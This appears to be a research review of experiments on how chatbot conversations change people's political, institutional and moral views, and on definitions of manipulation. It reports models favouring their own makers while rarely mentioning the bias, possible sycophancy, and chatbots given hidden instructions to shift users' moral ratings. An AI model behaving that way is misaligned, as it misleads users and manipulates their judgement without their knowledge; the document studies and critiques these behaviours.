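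As the days went by, participants in all three groups found the model more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation added little to these changes, and at first it reduced willingness to take advice by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. The researchers suggest that a model feels intrusive if it seems to know you too soon. But the model with memory had nothing in memory on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise are a likelier cause.

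After five days, people in the groups with memory and without personalisation were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. No group stayed away from chatbots, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice. If the effect is real, it matters for political views too, because people usually encounter disagreement through friends and acquaintances.

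*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) followed people for three weeks as they used a sycophantic, balanced or challenging model. Trends in using the model to answer subjective personal questions did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.99). The study is therefore not evidence that flattery breeds dependence, even though this use rose significantly only in the sycophantic group.

Neither study included questions about politics. The closest political evidence is the eight-week experiment with covert arguments about basic income, which compared one chatbot with another. Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to spend months with or without an ordinary chatbot that remembers them and then measured their political views.

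## Whether conversations change views on how institutions should be designed

In ranked-choice voting, people rank the candidates instead of picking one. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-place candidate and pass those ballots on to each voter's next choice, repeating this until someone has a majority. Only some American cities and a couple of states use the system, so a person who asks a chatbot about it may have no opinion yet, and may also have no opinion about how AI should behave. Views on such questions might therefore change more easily than views on candidates, which many people settle long before a campaign reaches them.

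*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how unsettled these views are. It analyses a 2023 study in four countries about how AI chatbots should behave, in which a control group of 1,094 people answered the same 44 questions twice without discussing them. For each question, the paper compares every pair of people to see whether the one who was more favourable the first time was still more favourable the second time. Its measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched. The median was 0.385, so about 31% of pairs switched, compared with 50% if answers were random. Careless answers explain some of this, but many people clearly had no firm view for a chatbot to change.

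Party loyalty still matters for some of these questions. Before a 2023 deliberative poll on American democracy, 57% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans supported ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*. The parties probably have less established positions on rules for chatbots.

### A deliberative poll as the standard

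Most of the evidence comes from a single experiment, reported in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). It examined how much ordinary chatbots influence people and whether that influence is for the better. People who disagree about a wealth tax will also disagree about whether a chatbot should make it more popular, so the direction of the change can't show whether the influence is good. The researchers therefore compared the chatbots with a way of changing minds that both sides might accept as fair.

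In a deliberative poll, a method James Fishkin proposed in 1988, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss proposals in small groups. The groups question experts who disagree with one another, and then everyone answers the survey again. Nearly 600 Americans considered 76 proposals in one such poll, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023). They spent 12 hours on this over a weekend or a few evenings, meeting by video on a platform that limits each speaking turn to 45 seconds.

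Hewitt and colleagues argue that this process avoids the usual objections to political influence. It favours no party, because the procedure is the same whichever way opinion moves. Participants learn facts and hear from opponents, and those who change their minds do so mainly because they find the reasons convincing. When a chatbot moves opinion in a similar way, the researchers take that as initial evidence that the chatbot's influence is good. They do not recommend training models to match the polls.

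### What ordinary chatbots did

In the experiment, 4,088 Americans recruited through Prolific rated proposals on one of 12 topics, using a scale from 0 to 10. The 65 proposals came from four deliberative polls. Thirty-six were about how AI chatbots should behave, 12 about climate and energy, nine about taxes and benefits, and eight about voting. Three-quarters of the participants then discussed their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, while the rest chatted about travel. Afterwards everyone rated the proposals again.

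The models had no instructions to persuade. In the policy conversations, their system prompt told them only not to reveal their name or maker. The instructions asked participants to use the chat to explore their own views, and participants could send or edit a ready-made message asking the chatbot to be their "discussion partner". The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. This setup is closer to ordinary use than an experiment in which the chatbot argues a fixed case, but few people would start such a conversation themselves.

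About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings moved by an average of 1.30 points on the AI questions and 0.94 points on the others. These figures count movement in either direction, so they don't show how far public opinion would shift. They also include some changes that would have happened anyway, since people rarely give the same answers twice. The models moved opinion more than the travel chats did, but the effect was modest compared with that of models instructed to persuade.

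The main result is that proposals that had gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more, on average, after the chatbot conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the AI questions (p = 0.01) and the other questions (p = 0.02). The travel chats produced no detectable association (p = 0.26 and 0.46), which suggests that discussing the subject made the difference. But the travel group was only a third the size of the other group, so its averages for each proposal were noisier, making an association harder to detect.

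People's views did not converge after the chatbot conversations as they had in the polls. The standard deviation of their ratings rose by about 0.1 points, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot probably agrees with its user more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

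The polls may also have done less to bring people's opinions together than this comparison implies. In the four-country study, Goyal and colleagues found that the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) fell by a median of 9.3% among people who deliberated, but it also fell by 5.8% among people who only answered the questions twice. In a larger study the year before, on rules for virtual worlds, it fell by 4.0% among people who deliberated and by 6.8% among those who did not.

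Participants found some models more accurate and enjoyable than others, but the models' effects on opinion did not reliably differ. The difference was significant for only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets (p = 0.01). In 12 independent tests, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

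### Ranked-choice voting and the ease of voting

Three of the eight proposals on voting would introduce ranked-choice voting in general elections for congressional, state and local office. The other five concern how elections are run, and include requiring photo ID that voters obtained with proof of citizenship, ending most postal and early voting, making election day a holiday, and fining people who don't vote.

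Ranked-choice voting became more popular in the 2023 deliberative poll. The table shows support for using it in congressional primaries, which is close to what DeliberationBench asked about.

| Group | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Republicans | 32% | 40% | 38% |
| Democrats | 57% | 64% | 62% |

About half of the gain lasted. Both parties moved by similar amounts, so the gap between them stayed at about 25 points. Support for using ranked-choice voting in state general elections reached 57% after deliberation, according to the *Deliberative Democracy poll* from FairVote, which campaigns for the system. The Stanford lab lists support for using it in state and local general elections among the lasting gains, but not support for using it in general elections for Congress.

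A chatbot that explains ranked-choice voting clearly might well make it more popular too, but DeliberationBench is weak evidence for this. Hewitt and colleagues tested the association with the polls across 29 American policy questions together, and 21 of those had nothing to do with voting. The three questions on ranked-choice voting also provide little more evidence than one would, because someone who likes the system for Congress will usually like it for a city council.

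Deliberation has moved some people away from their party's usual position on how easy voting should be. Votebeat (2025) reports on a deliberative poll in Pennsylvania in which Republican support for at least 11 days of early in-person voting rose from 43% to 57%. Democratic support for photo ID with proof of citizenship, one of DeliberationBench's proposals, rose from under half to 57%. A left-leaning chatbot that argued against voter ID would push people away from that proposal, and comparing its effect with the poll results could reveal this.

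However, published results from the same poll don't always agree. The Stanford lab announced in 2023 that support for online voter registration rose from 45% to 65%, but its later follow-up study puts support after deliberation at 56%. Fishkin and Larry Diamond, who ran the poll together, wrote in an essay excerpted by Election Law Blog that the share of Republicans who thought more opportunities to register would mean more fraud fell to 30%. The follow-up puts it at 41%. The follow-up may cover a slightly different set of people, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps of nine and 11 points. Neither question is in DeliberationBench, but such gaps are larger than many of the opinion changes a benchmark would need to measure.

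People who have not deliberated may also reach a different conclusion. In November 2024, voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected statewide measures that would have introduced ranked-choice voting. The poll measures what people think after studying a question, so these results don't refute it. But a chatbot that shifted opinion as the poll did would have helped the measures' supporters. They would say it was informing voters, and opponents would probably call it interference.

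### When the chatbot is also the subject

More than half of the proposals in DeliberationBench are about chatbots. Participants talked with a chatbot about whether chatbots should seem human, whether romantic relationships with them are acceptable, and whether they should draw on past conversations without telling the user. The travel chats help account for the possibility that people might change their views of chatbots just by using one, but they can't show whether a model's answers favour AI or the company that made it.

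Some models favour their makers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and scored how favourable the replies were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own company more favourably, but the researchers found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The bias was small enough that a user would be unlikely to notice it in normal use. On a scale from 0 (impartial) to 1 (completely partial), xAI's models scored 0.15. In one of the more extreme replies, about an allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data, a DeepSeek model advised against regulating DeepSeek more and added that OpenAI was facing lawsuits over its own use of data.

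*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in Claude. When a user was thinking of investing in an AI company, Claude models rated a collapse of the AI boom as less likely if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI, and their answers rarely mentioned that the estimate was biased. GPT models did not show this bias, which seems to conflict with Finke and Casper's result for OpenAI, though the tasks were quite different.

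Models may also favour AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary models predicted by about 10%. The six models in DeliberationBench had similar effects, but this is only partly reassuring, because a comparison between models would not reveal a bias they all share. None of these three studies measured whether users' opinions changed. It is still unknown whether chatbots make people more or less willing to regulate AI.

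The deliberative poll is also a weaker standard on this subject. Stanford ran it with Meta, which makes one of the six models in the experiment, Llama 4 Scout. Only 393 of the participants were American. The poll took place in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, when many people had barely used a chatbot. Someone who now uses one every day might reach a different view of how human chatbots should seem, even after the same briefing and discussion.

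### Whether matching the polls shows good influence

A chatbot's effects on opinion can correlate with a deliberative poll's even when some of them go in the opposite direction. Suppose that deliberation changes support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and a chatbot changes it by +0.8, +0.5 and +0.2. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, but the chatbot increased support for the third proposal, while deliberation reduced it. A chatbot that increased support for every proposal could therefore do well on a test based on correlation.

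The results may also match because both methods present people with the same arguments. Most people know little about hydrogen fuel or the estate tax, and anyone who explains these subjects will probably mention the same few well-known arguments. If those arguments mostly favour a proposal, support for it should rise with either method. That would be a good way for a chatbot to influence people, but it tells us little about subjects where the standard arguments are one-sided or wrong. Hewitt and colleagues caution that chatbots may change minds through a different process from deliberation.

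Deliberation may not change views through reasons alone. Goyal and colleagues studied a 2021 event in which 617 people from American colleges discussed political, climate and economic reforms. Opinion in each group tended to move towards the side that had received more support in the discussion, even among people who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger in groups whose members supported their points with more examples and anecdotes. This may mean the arguments mattered, but the study can't separate the effect of a good argument from the wish to fit in.

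Somebody also has to write the briefings and choose the experts, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this without any bias. In Stanford FSI's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, Diamond says the 2023 results will "give momentum to reformers" who want ranked-choice voting, among other changes. His remark doesn't show that the briefings were slanted, and the lab publishes them on its *Results of America in One Room* page, so opponents can check them.

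Hewitt and colleagues also note that all their data come from Americans. They add that not everyone shares the liberal democratic tradition that treats free discussion among equals as the best test of an opinion. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last suitable poll, and they expect the questions on AI to become outdated quickly. The 2025 Pennsylvania poll did cover immigration, but only in that state, according to Stanford FSI's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*.

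The most difficult case is a chatbot that does better than the poll. Suppose a new study shows that ranked-choice voting works much worse than its supporters claimed. A chatbot that told people about the study should reduce support for the system, but this would lower the chatbot's score on DeliberationBench. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference individually, and they regard differences that benefit the model's maker as especially worrying. This is sensible, but someone then has to judge which arguments are good, and using a poll was appealing largely because it avoided such judgements. The comparison is therefore useful for identifying chatbots that need a closer look, but a match with the poll is only weak evidence that a chatbot's influence is good.

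### Other experiments on reform

Few other experiments deal with how institutions should work. Most persuasion experiments concern policies or candidates. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared how persuasive leading models were on the minimum wage and college tuition. One of the petitions in the British study of political action was about democratic reform, but the chatbots in that study were told to win signatures.

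Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with a fact-checking AI reduced their confidence in these claims, and the strongest believers changed the most. People who think fraud is common presumably want stricter voting rules, so correcting the belief might also change their views on the rules. But the belief is about what happened in the election, and someone could give it up and still want photo ID at the polls.

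The closest study on AI governance is *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which used group exercises rather than one-to-one chats. Before and after two of these exercises, participants said whether the public has useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose after both exercises. However, people who have just spent time giving their views may well be inclined to say that such views are useful.

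No published experiment appears to have tested ordinary chatbot conversations about constitutional reform, such as changing how supreme court judges are chosen. The evidence on electoral reform comes mainly from roughly 500 participants in DeliberationBench, who rated reform proposals before and immediately after talking with a chatbot about voting for about ten minutes.

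## Whether moral and philosophical views move in the same way

Some researchers have tested whether chatbots can change moral views directly. A moral view can be a judgement on one case, a general leaning, or a considered philosophical position. For example, a woman may think a doctor was wrong to lie to a dying patient. She may also tend to judge acts by rules more than by results. And she may hold, after thinking through the objections, that lying is wrong even when it does good. A chatbot could talk her out of her judgement about the doctor without changing her general leaning or her philosophical position.

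Most experiments have measured judgements on single cases. One team measured general leanings, and a few researchers asked about disputed moral questions such as the sale of kidneys. Nobody seems to have studied people who had already worked out a philosophical position.

### Advice about the trolley problem

This research began with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

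For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers showed each American participant one of these answers, then asked for the participant's own judgement. When the dilemma involved pushing someone off a bridge to save the five, 63% approved after reading ChatGPT's case for the sacrifice, and 25% after reading its case against. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%.

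About 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That figure alone is compatible with the shift in approval, because if 44% would have approved without advice, only 19% of each group had to change their answers to move approval up to 63% in one group and down to 25% in the other. But the judgements participants said they would have made without advice also differed according to the advice they had read, when random assignment should have made them similar. Many participants were therefore mistaken about the influence or unwilling to admit it. They were readier to see it in others, since only 67% expected other participants to have judged the same way without advice.

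The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. This removed people who had barely read the advice and so were probably less influenced by it. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) kept everyone. Ikeda gave 1,814 Japanese adults advice on one of four questions and compared their answers with those of 111 people who had received none. Advice changed judgements about the switch version but had no detectable effect on the bridge version, where Krügel and colleagues had found that it could reverse the majority's view. Ikeda suggests that judgements based on strong negative emotions resist advice. The results may also differ partly because only Krügel and colleagues excluded inattentive participants.

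### Advice with and without reasons

In May 2023, the German team behind the first study tested whether ChatGPT's arguments or its recommendation alone changed people's judgments. For *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, they reused two of the earlier answers on the bridge version and showed some participants only the recommendation. The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants thought it right to push the stranger.

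| Named adviser | Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | With reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | Without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | With reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | Without reasons | 78% | 19% |

People rated the advice as more plausible when it came with reasons, but they were no more likely to follow it. This appears to be the moral deference that worries philosophers.

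Because the moral advisor's recommendation worked just as well without a justification, the team looked for an explanation in the dilemma rather than the chatbot. They reasoned that every option is terrible, so any recommendation offers a way out, and people may then find a justification for having taken it. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice credited ChatGPT with less moral authority than others credited the moral advisor, but they rated the same words as more plausible. The published version, *Justification optional*, only suggests that advice might offer such a way out. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, so the experiment compared two labels rather than two advisers.

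A less worrying explanation is that the trolley problem makes the main reasons on each side fairly obvious. Anyone who reads that a push would kill one person and save five already knows the main argument for pushing, and can easily think of the argument against. A recommendation might lead people to favor one of these arguments over the other, so that three more sentences of argument add little. Reasons could matter much more on an unfamiliar question, as information did in the experiments on policy.

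Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used dilemmas that people might take to a chatbot. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that a stranger would pay $300. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read four sentences of advice on each dilemma. Their judgements were about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale after selfish advice than after unselfish advice. It again made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a man with a doctorate in philosophy, although participants considered the philosopher more reliable.

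In the second study, 490 people first tried a chatbot that gave half of them useless advice. For example, it told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated this chatbot very poorly, but its later advice about the laptop or a used car influenced them as much as the good chatbot's did. In the third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

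This is an odd kind of deference. A patient defers to a doctor because she thinks the doctor is reliable, and she would presumably stop if the doctor prescribed something absurd. These participants seem to have rejected advice that was obvious nonsense and let the rest influence them, whatever its source had said before. Judging advice this way would protect people from a broken chatbot but not from one with a consistent slant.

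The source of a moral argument may matter more to people than these comparisons suggest. In *A moral Turing test*, participants often could not tell AI-written moral justifications from human ones, and they agreed more with those they believed were human. But they may have believed a justification was human because they agreed with it, if they assumed that a machine wouldn't share their view.

Some people are easier to influence than others. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, showed 130 younger and older Japanese adults a ChatGPT argument against their first answer to the trolley problem. About a third reversed their judgement (32% in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version). Some would probably have done so anyway, but the study had no comparison group to show how many. The differences between participants are more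 informative. People who had been unsure or found the judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it, while trust in AI made no detectable difference. Ikeda similarly found that people who generally worry about making wrong decisions followed advice more, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert. Both results fit the idea that advice relieves people of a difficult choice.

### Whether a changed judgement lasts, or even grows

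*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments lasted beyond the conversations. If people follow advice mainly to escape a difficult choice, its influence might instead fade once they have made the choice. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated eight scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. After each rating, they spoke for five minutes with a chatbot based on ByteDance's Doubao model.

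For four of the scenes, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each scene again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenes again about two weeks later.

| Conversation | Before | After | Two weeks later |
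|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

After subtracting the downward drift in ratings that followed neutral chats, the effect of arguing for leniency was 0.47 points both straight after the conversation and two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say that the effects strengthened over the two weeks, citing a rise in the standardised effect of arguing for leniency from 0.83 to 1.05, but the ratings at those two times did not differ significantly in either direction. The effect of arguing for strictness did rise slightly, but with 26 people this could easily be chance.

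Another problem is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. As in Walter's trial on immigration, extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again (regression to the mean). Thinking about a scene for five minutes might also moderate a hasty rating, and the neutral chats didn't prompt people to think about the scenes they had rated.

Teng and colleagues tried to rule out regression to the mean by comparing these scenes with scenes from neutral chats whose ratings had started on the same side of the scale. Immediately after the conversation, only the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved, so the conversations probably had some effect. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition also fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered barely changed. Because this narrowed the gap between them, the results are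 only weak evidence that the influence lasted and no evidence that it grew.

The effect could in principle still grow over time. People may remember an argument but forget that they distrusted its source, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. They may also keep thinking about a question the conversation raised. Researchers could test for this with several follow-ups and a control group that discusses the same scenes with a chatbot given no aim. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers in military decisions, people's choices moved towards the robot's advice but often moved back towards their first preferences when they received other input.

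Participants in Hong Kong also rated how severely the person in each scene deserved punishment. These ratings shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction at first, but the overall effect had disappeared after two weeks, and the results for strictness and leniency were inconsistent. People the chatbot had persuaded to see favouring a relative as less immoral did not reliably want a lighter punishment for it. This may be because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality. Still, a changed judgement that doesn't extend to such a closely related question seems unlikely to reflect a change in moral outlook.

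The paper's evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is that they found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is much weaker evidence than in the trolley study, because people can notice that a chatbot is meant to change their minds and still like it.

### Measuring a moral leaning

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied people's general leanings towards two moral theories, deontology and utilitarianism. In deontology, whether an act is right depends on rules and duties, so killing an innocent person can be wrong even if it would save several others. In utilitarianism, the right act is the one whose consequences produce the most well-being overall.

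A single trolley problem can't measure these leanings separately. Someone who approves of the push may care a lot about saving lives, or may just not mind killing. The researchers therefore used a method called process dissociation, which relies on 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten, the act does more good than harm, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, it does too little good to justify the harm, and both theories reject it. In the method's usual form, the calculation is:

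- Utilitarian leaning (U) = share of acts rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict
- Deontological leaning (D) = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose Anna rejects nine of the ten acts that do little good and six of the ten that do more good than harm. Her U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her D is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Ben accepts all 20 acts, so his U and D are both 0. He would look like the stronger utilitarian if we counted only how often each of them accepts harm for the greater good, but he also accepts harm that does little good.

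In the first experiment, 124 people answered the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with a version of GPT-4o that followed either deontological or utilitarian principles, and then answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. Immediately after the discussions, the group that had talked to the deontological chatbot leaned 0.90 standard deviations (SD) further towards deontology than the other group, and the group that had talked to the utilitarian chatbot leaned 0.98 SD further towards utilitarianism. After two weeks, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73 SD.

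These effects are large, and the researchers avoided the main weakness of the Hong Kong study by assigning the direction of influence at random. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, including the ones they had discussed, so some may have remembered what they decided about a particular case without becoming more utilitarian in general. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit such memories. New dilemmas at the last session would have been a better safeguard, since a general leaning should also affect answers to cases the participants hadn't discussed.

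The second experiment partly tested this. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies that they had not discussed with the chatbot, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation and torture in the interrogation of terrorists. A control group answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. The researchers report that the deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological leaning and thereby made them less favourable to new policies. They estimate that this reduced support for abortion rights by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They found no such effects for the utilitarian chatbot, and suggest that people who focus on consequences can still disagree about what those will be.

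However, the half-point is an indirect effect, calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on people's leaning by the relationship between leaning and policy views. That relationship may have other causes. Religious people, for example, might be more likely both to reject harmful acts in dilemmas and to oppose abortion. The calculation could then produce an indirect effect even if the chatbot had changed nobody's view of abortion. Directly comparing average support between the randomly assigned groups would be more convincing.

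The researchers deliberately gave these models their principles, but a commercial model's leaning can also change without an announcement. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

### Kidney sales and digital minds

Views on whether people should be free to sell a kidney are closer to a philosophical position, because they involve principles about bodies, money and exploitation. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, studied 632 Americans, who either talked with GPT-3.5 as it argued for legal kidney markets or, in the control group, wrote a paragraph about their own view. The chatbot used utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative arguments. Each kind raised support at first, by about 0.6 points on average on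 a nine-point scale, and none did reliably better than the others.

The difference between people who had talked with the chatbot and the control group was no longer statistically significant at seven weeks or at 18. The chatbot group was still 0.32 points more favourable at 18 weeks than at the start, which Sheen presents as durable change. In a second experiment with 867 people, GPT-4o argued for either kidney markets or free trade, and the difference from the control group was no longer significant after one week. Some influence may well have lasted, but the experiments were too imprecise to show it.

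A week after the second experiment, participants tried to write down an argument from the conversation. Those who remembered one accurately had not changed their views any more than those who didn't (correlation −0.01). People with a considered position can usually say what supports it, so the change in views looks more like a shift in attitude than a new considered position.

In another online experiment, with 397 Americans, GPT-4o argued to some participants that harming a "digital human", a hypothetical computer simulation of a person's whole body and brain, would be as wrong as harming a biological human. It argued the same about harming chimpanzees to the rest. On a scale where 100 means as bad as harming a typical human, the average rating for digital humans rose from 44 to 57. For chimpanzees it rose from 84 to 88, although ratings that high had little room to rise.

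Participants also became more willing to believe that digital humans could suffer, and the average rose from 54 to 64. The researchers had told everyone at the start that digital humans would suffer exactly as people do, so many evidently didn't accept this. According to the analysis, changed beliefs about suffering account for 5.9 points of the rise in concern for chimpanzees and 0.6 points of the rise for digital humans. These figures may be swapped, since concern for chimpanzees rose by only 3.7 points in total. If so, changed beliefs about suffering explain about half of the 12.5-point rise for digital humans.

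Some participants may therefore have kept the principle that suffering matters, whoever suffers, and changed their minds about who can suffer. This resembles the policy experiments, where people changed their conclusions after receiving new information. But whether a simulation could suffer is itself a philosophical question, and nobody can look up the answer. The experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to changing a philosophical view with a chatbot, though few participants are likely to have thought about the question before.

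Participants could also easily guess what the researchers wanted. At the end, they saw their earlier answers and an instruction to change them if their views had changed. The researchers think this sort of pressure probably explains some or much of the result.

In a small study, *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025), 101 participants reported a weaker commitment to eating meat after a brief conversation with GPT-4o. This is only an early test, and saying one is less committed to eating meat is far from giving it up.

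### When real money is at stake

In most of these experiments, participants had nothing to lose by changing their answer. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, which was not instructed to persuade them. Others discussed it with another participant or decided alone.

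Average donations were £25.80 after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the study could have missed an effect of a few pounds. Participants still found the AI far more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, so ratings of how convincing a chatbot is may be a poor guide to whether it changes what people do.

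When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggested donations averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions, and it affirmed the person's own plan in 87% of cases. The model did not pass on the very demanding moral view it gave when asked directly, apparently because it adapted to the person asking. The "morally programmed" models had instructions to stick to a principle, so their effects may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

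But directive advice can affect behaviour. Maier and colleagues cite research by Leib and colleagues in which advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from an AI or a person.

### What these studies leave out

Most of the models in these experiments are old. Both trolley experiments by the German team used ChatGPT answers from December 2022, and the team later reported that ChatGPT no longer took sides on that dilemma. Current models may argue better, but if they usually decline to give a verdict, people can't as easily use them to avoid making a hard choice themselves. Researchers have not tested which difference has more effect.

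The larger gap is that no experiment recruited people for their considered views, such as moral philosophers, clergy or long-standing vegetarians. The results from Japan suggest that such people would be harder to influence, since they are presumably more confident and find the questions less difficult. But they might also take a good objection more seriously than someone clicking through a survey, and a philosopher who gives up one principle may have to revise many judgements that depend on it.

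To test this, researchers could ask such people to write down their position and their reasons, then randomly assign them to discuss it with a chatbot that raises the strongest objections or with one that only asks for clarification. Some weeks later, the participants would judge new cases and explain their answers to someone who disagrees. If a participant had abandoned her position but couldn't say which objection had changed her mind, she would have been persuaded in much the same way as the people who read a bare recommendation about the bridge.

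## What separates legitimate influence from manipulation

Suppose two people discuss rent control with chatbots and both end up opposing it. One chatbot described what happened to housing in cities that tried the policy, while the other played on its user's fear of losing her home. Both users might show the same 10-point shift in a survey experiment. Most people would still say the first user learned something and the second was manipulated.

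Philosophers, lawmakers and AI companies draw this line in different places. Three imaginary chatbots help to show where they disagree:

- The one-sided chatbot argues for lower rail fares. Everything it states is true, but it leaves out every fact that counts against them.
- The balanced chatbot gives equal space to the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism and to the large studies that found no link.
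- The secret chatbot has hidden instructions to favour a carbon tax. Its user doesn't know this, but she would support the tax if she had time to think it through.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting someone to do what she was not at first inclined to do. Good arguments and threats can do that too, so a definition has to distinguish manipulation from both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

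An influential proposal of the first kind, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition fits the secret chatbot well but fits guilt trips poorly, because their victims often know what is going on. Other philosophers count any non-rational influence as manipulation, but that would include dressing up for a job interview.

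Robert Noggle's original account is one of the trickery views. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's states of mind fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, if too much of it goes to something of little relevance. This last point matters for chatbots because it means someone can manipulate people using only true statements.

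Noggle holds that manipulators try to induce what they themselves regard as a fault, so an activist who sincerely spreads a false rumour is mistaken but not manipulative. Hanna objects that the fault should be objective. Another objection is that nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative even though they needn't trick anyone. In 2025 Noggle answered that pressure also works through a mistake, because the target gives in against her own better judgement. Cohen doubts this and argues that manipulation has no strict definition and isn't even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to get along.

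In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) describes Noggle's account as the most significant of those that focus on the influencer. But such accounts are hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Klenk's alternative may suit chatbots better. It treats manipulators as negligent because they don't care whether their method shows people real reasons. A developer who picks each reply by how much it will probably change the listener's views, as the British researchers did in some experiments, is using a method of that kind, even if most of the replies are true.

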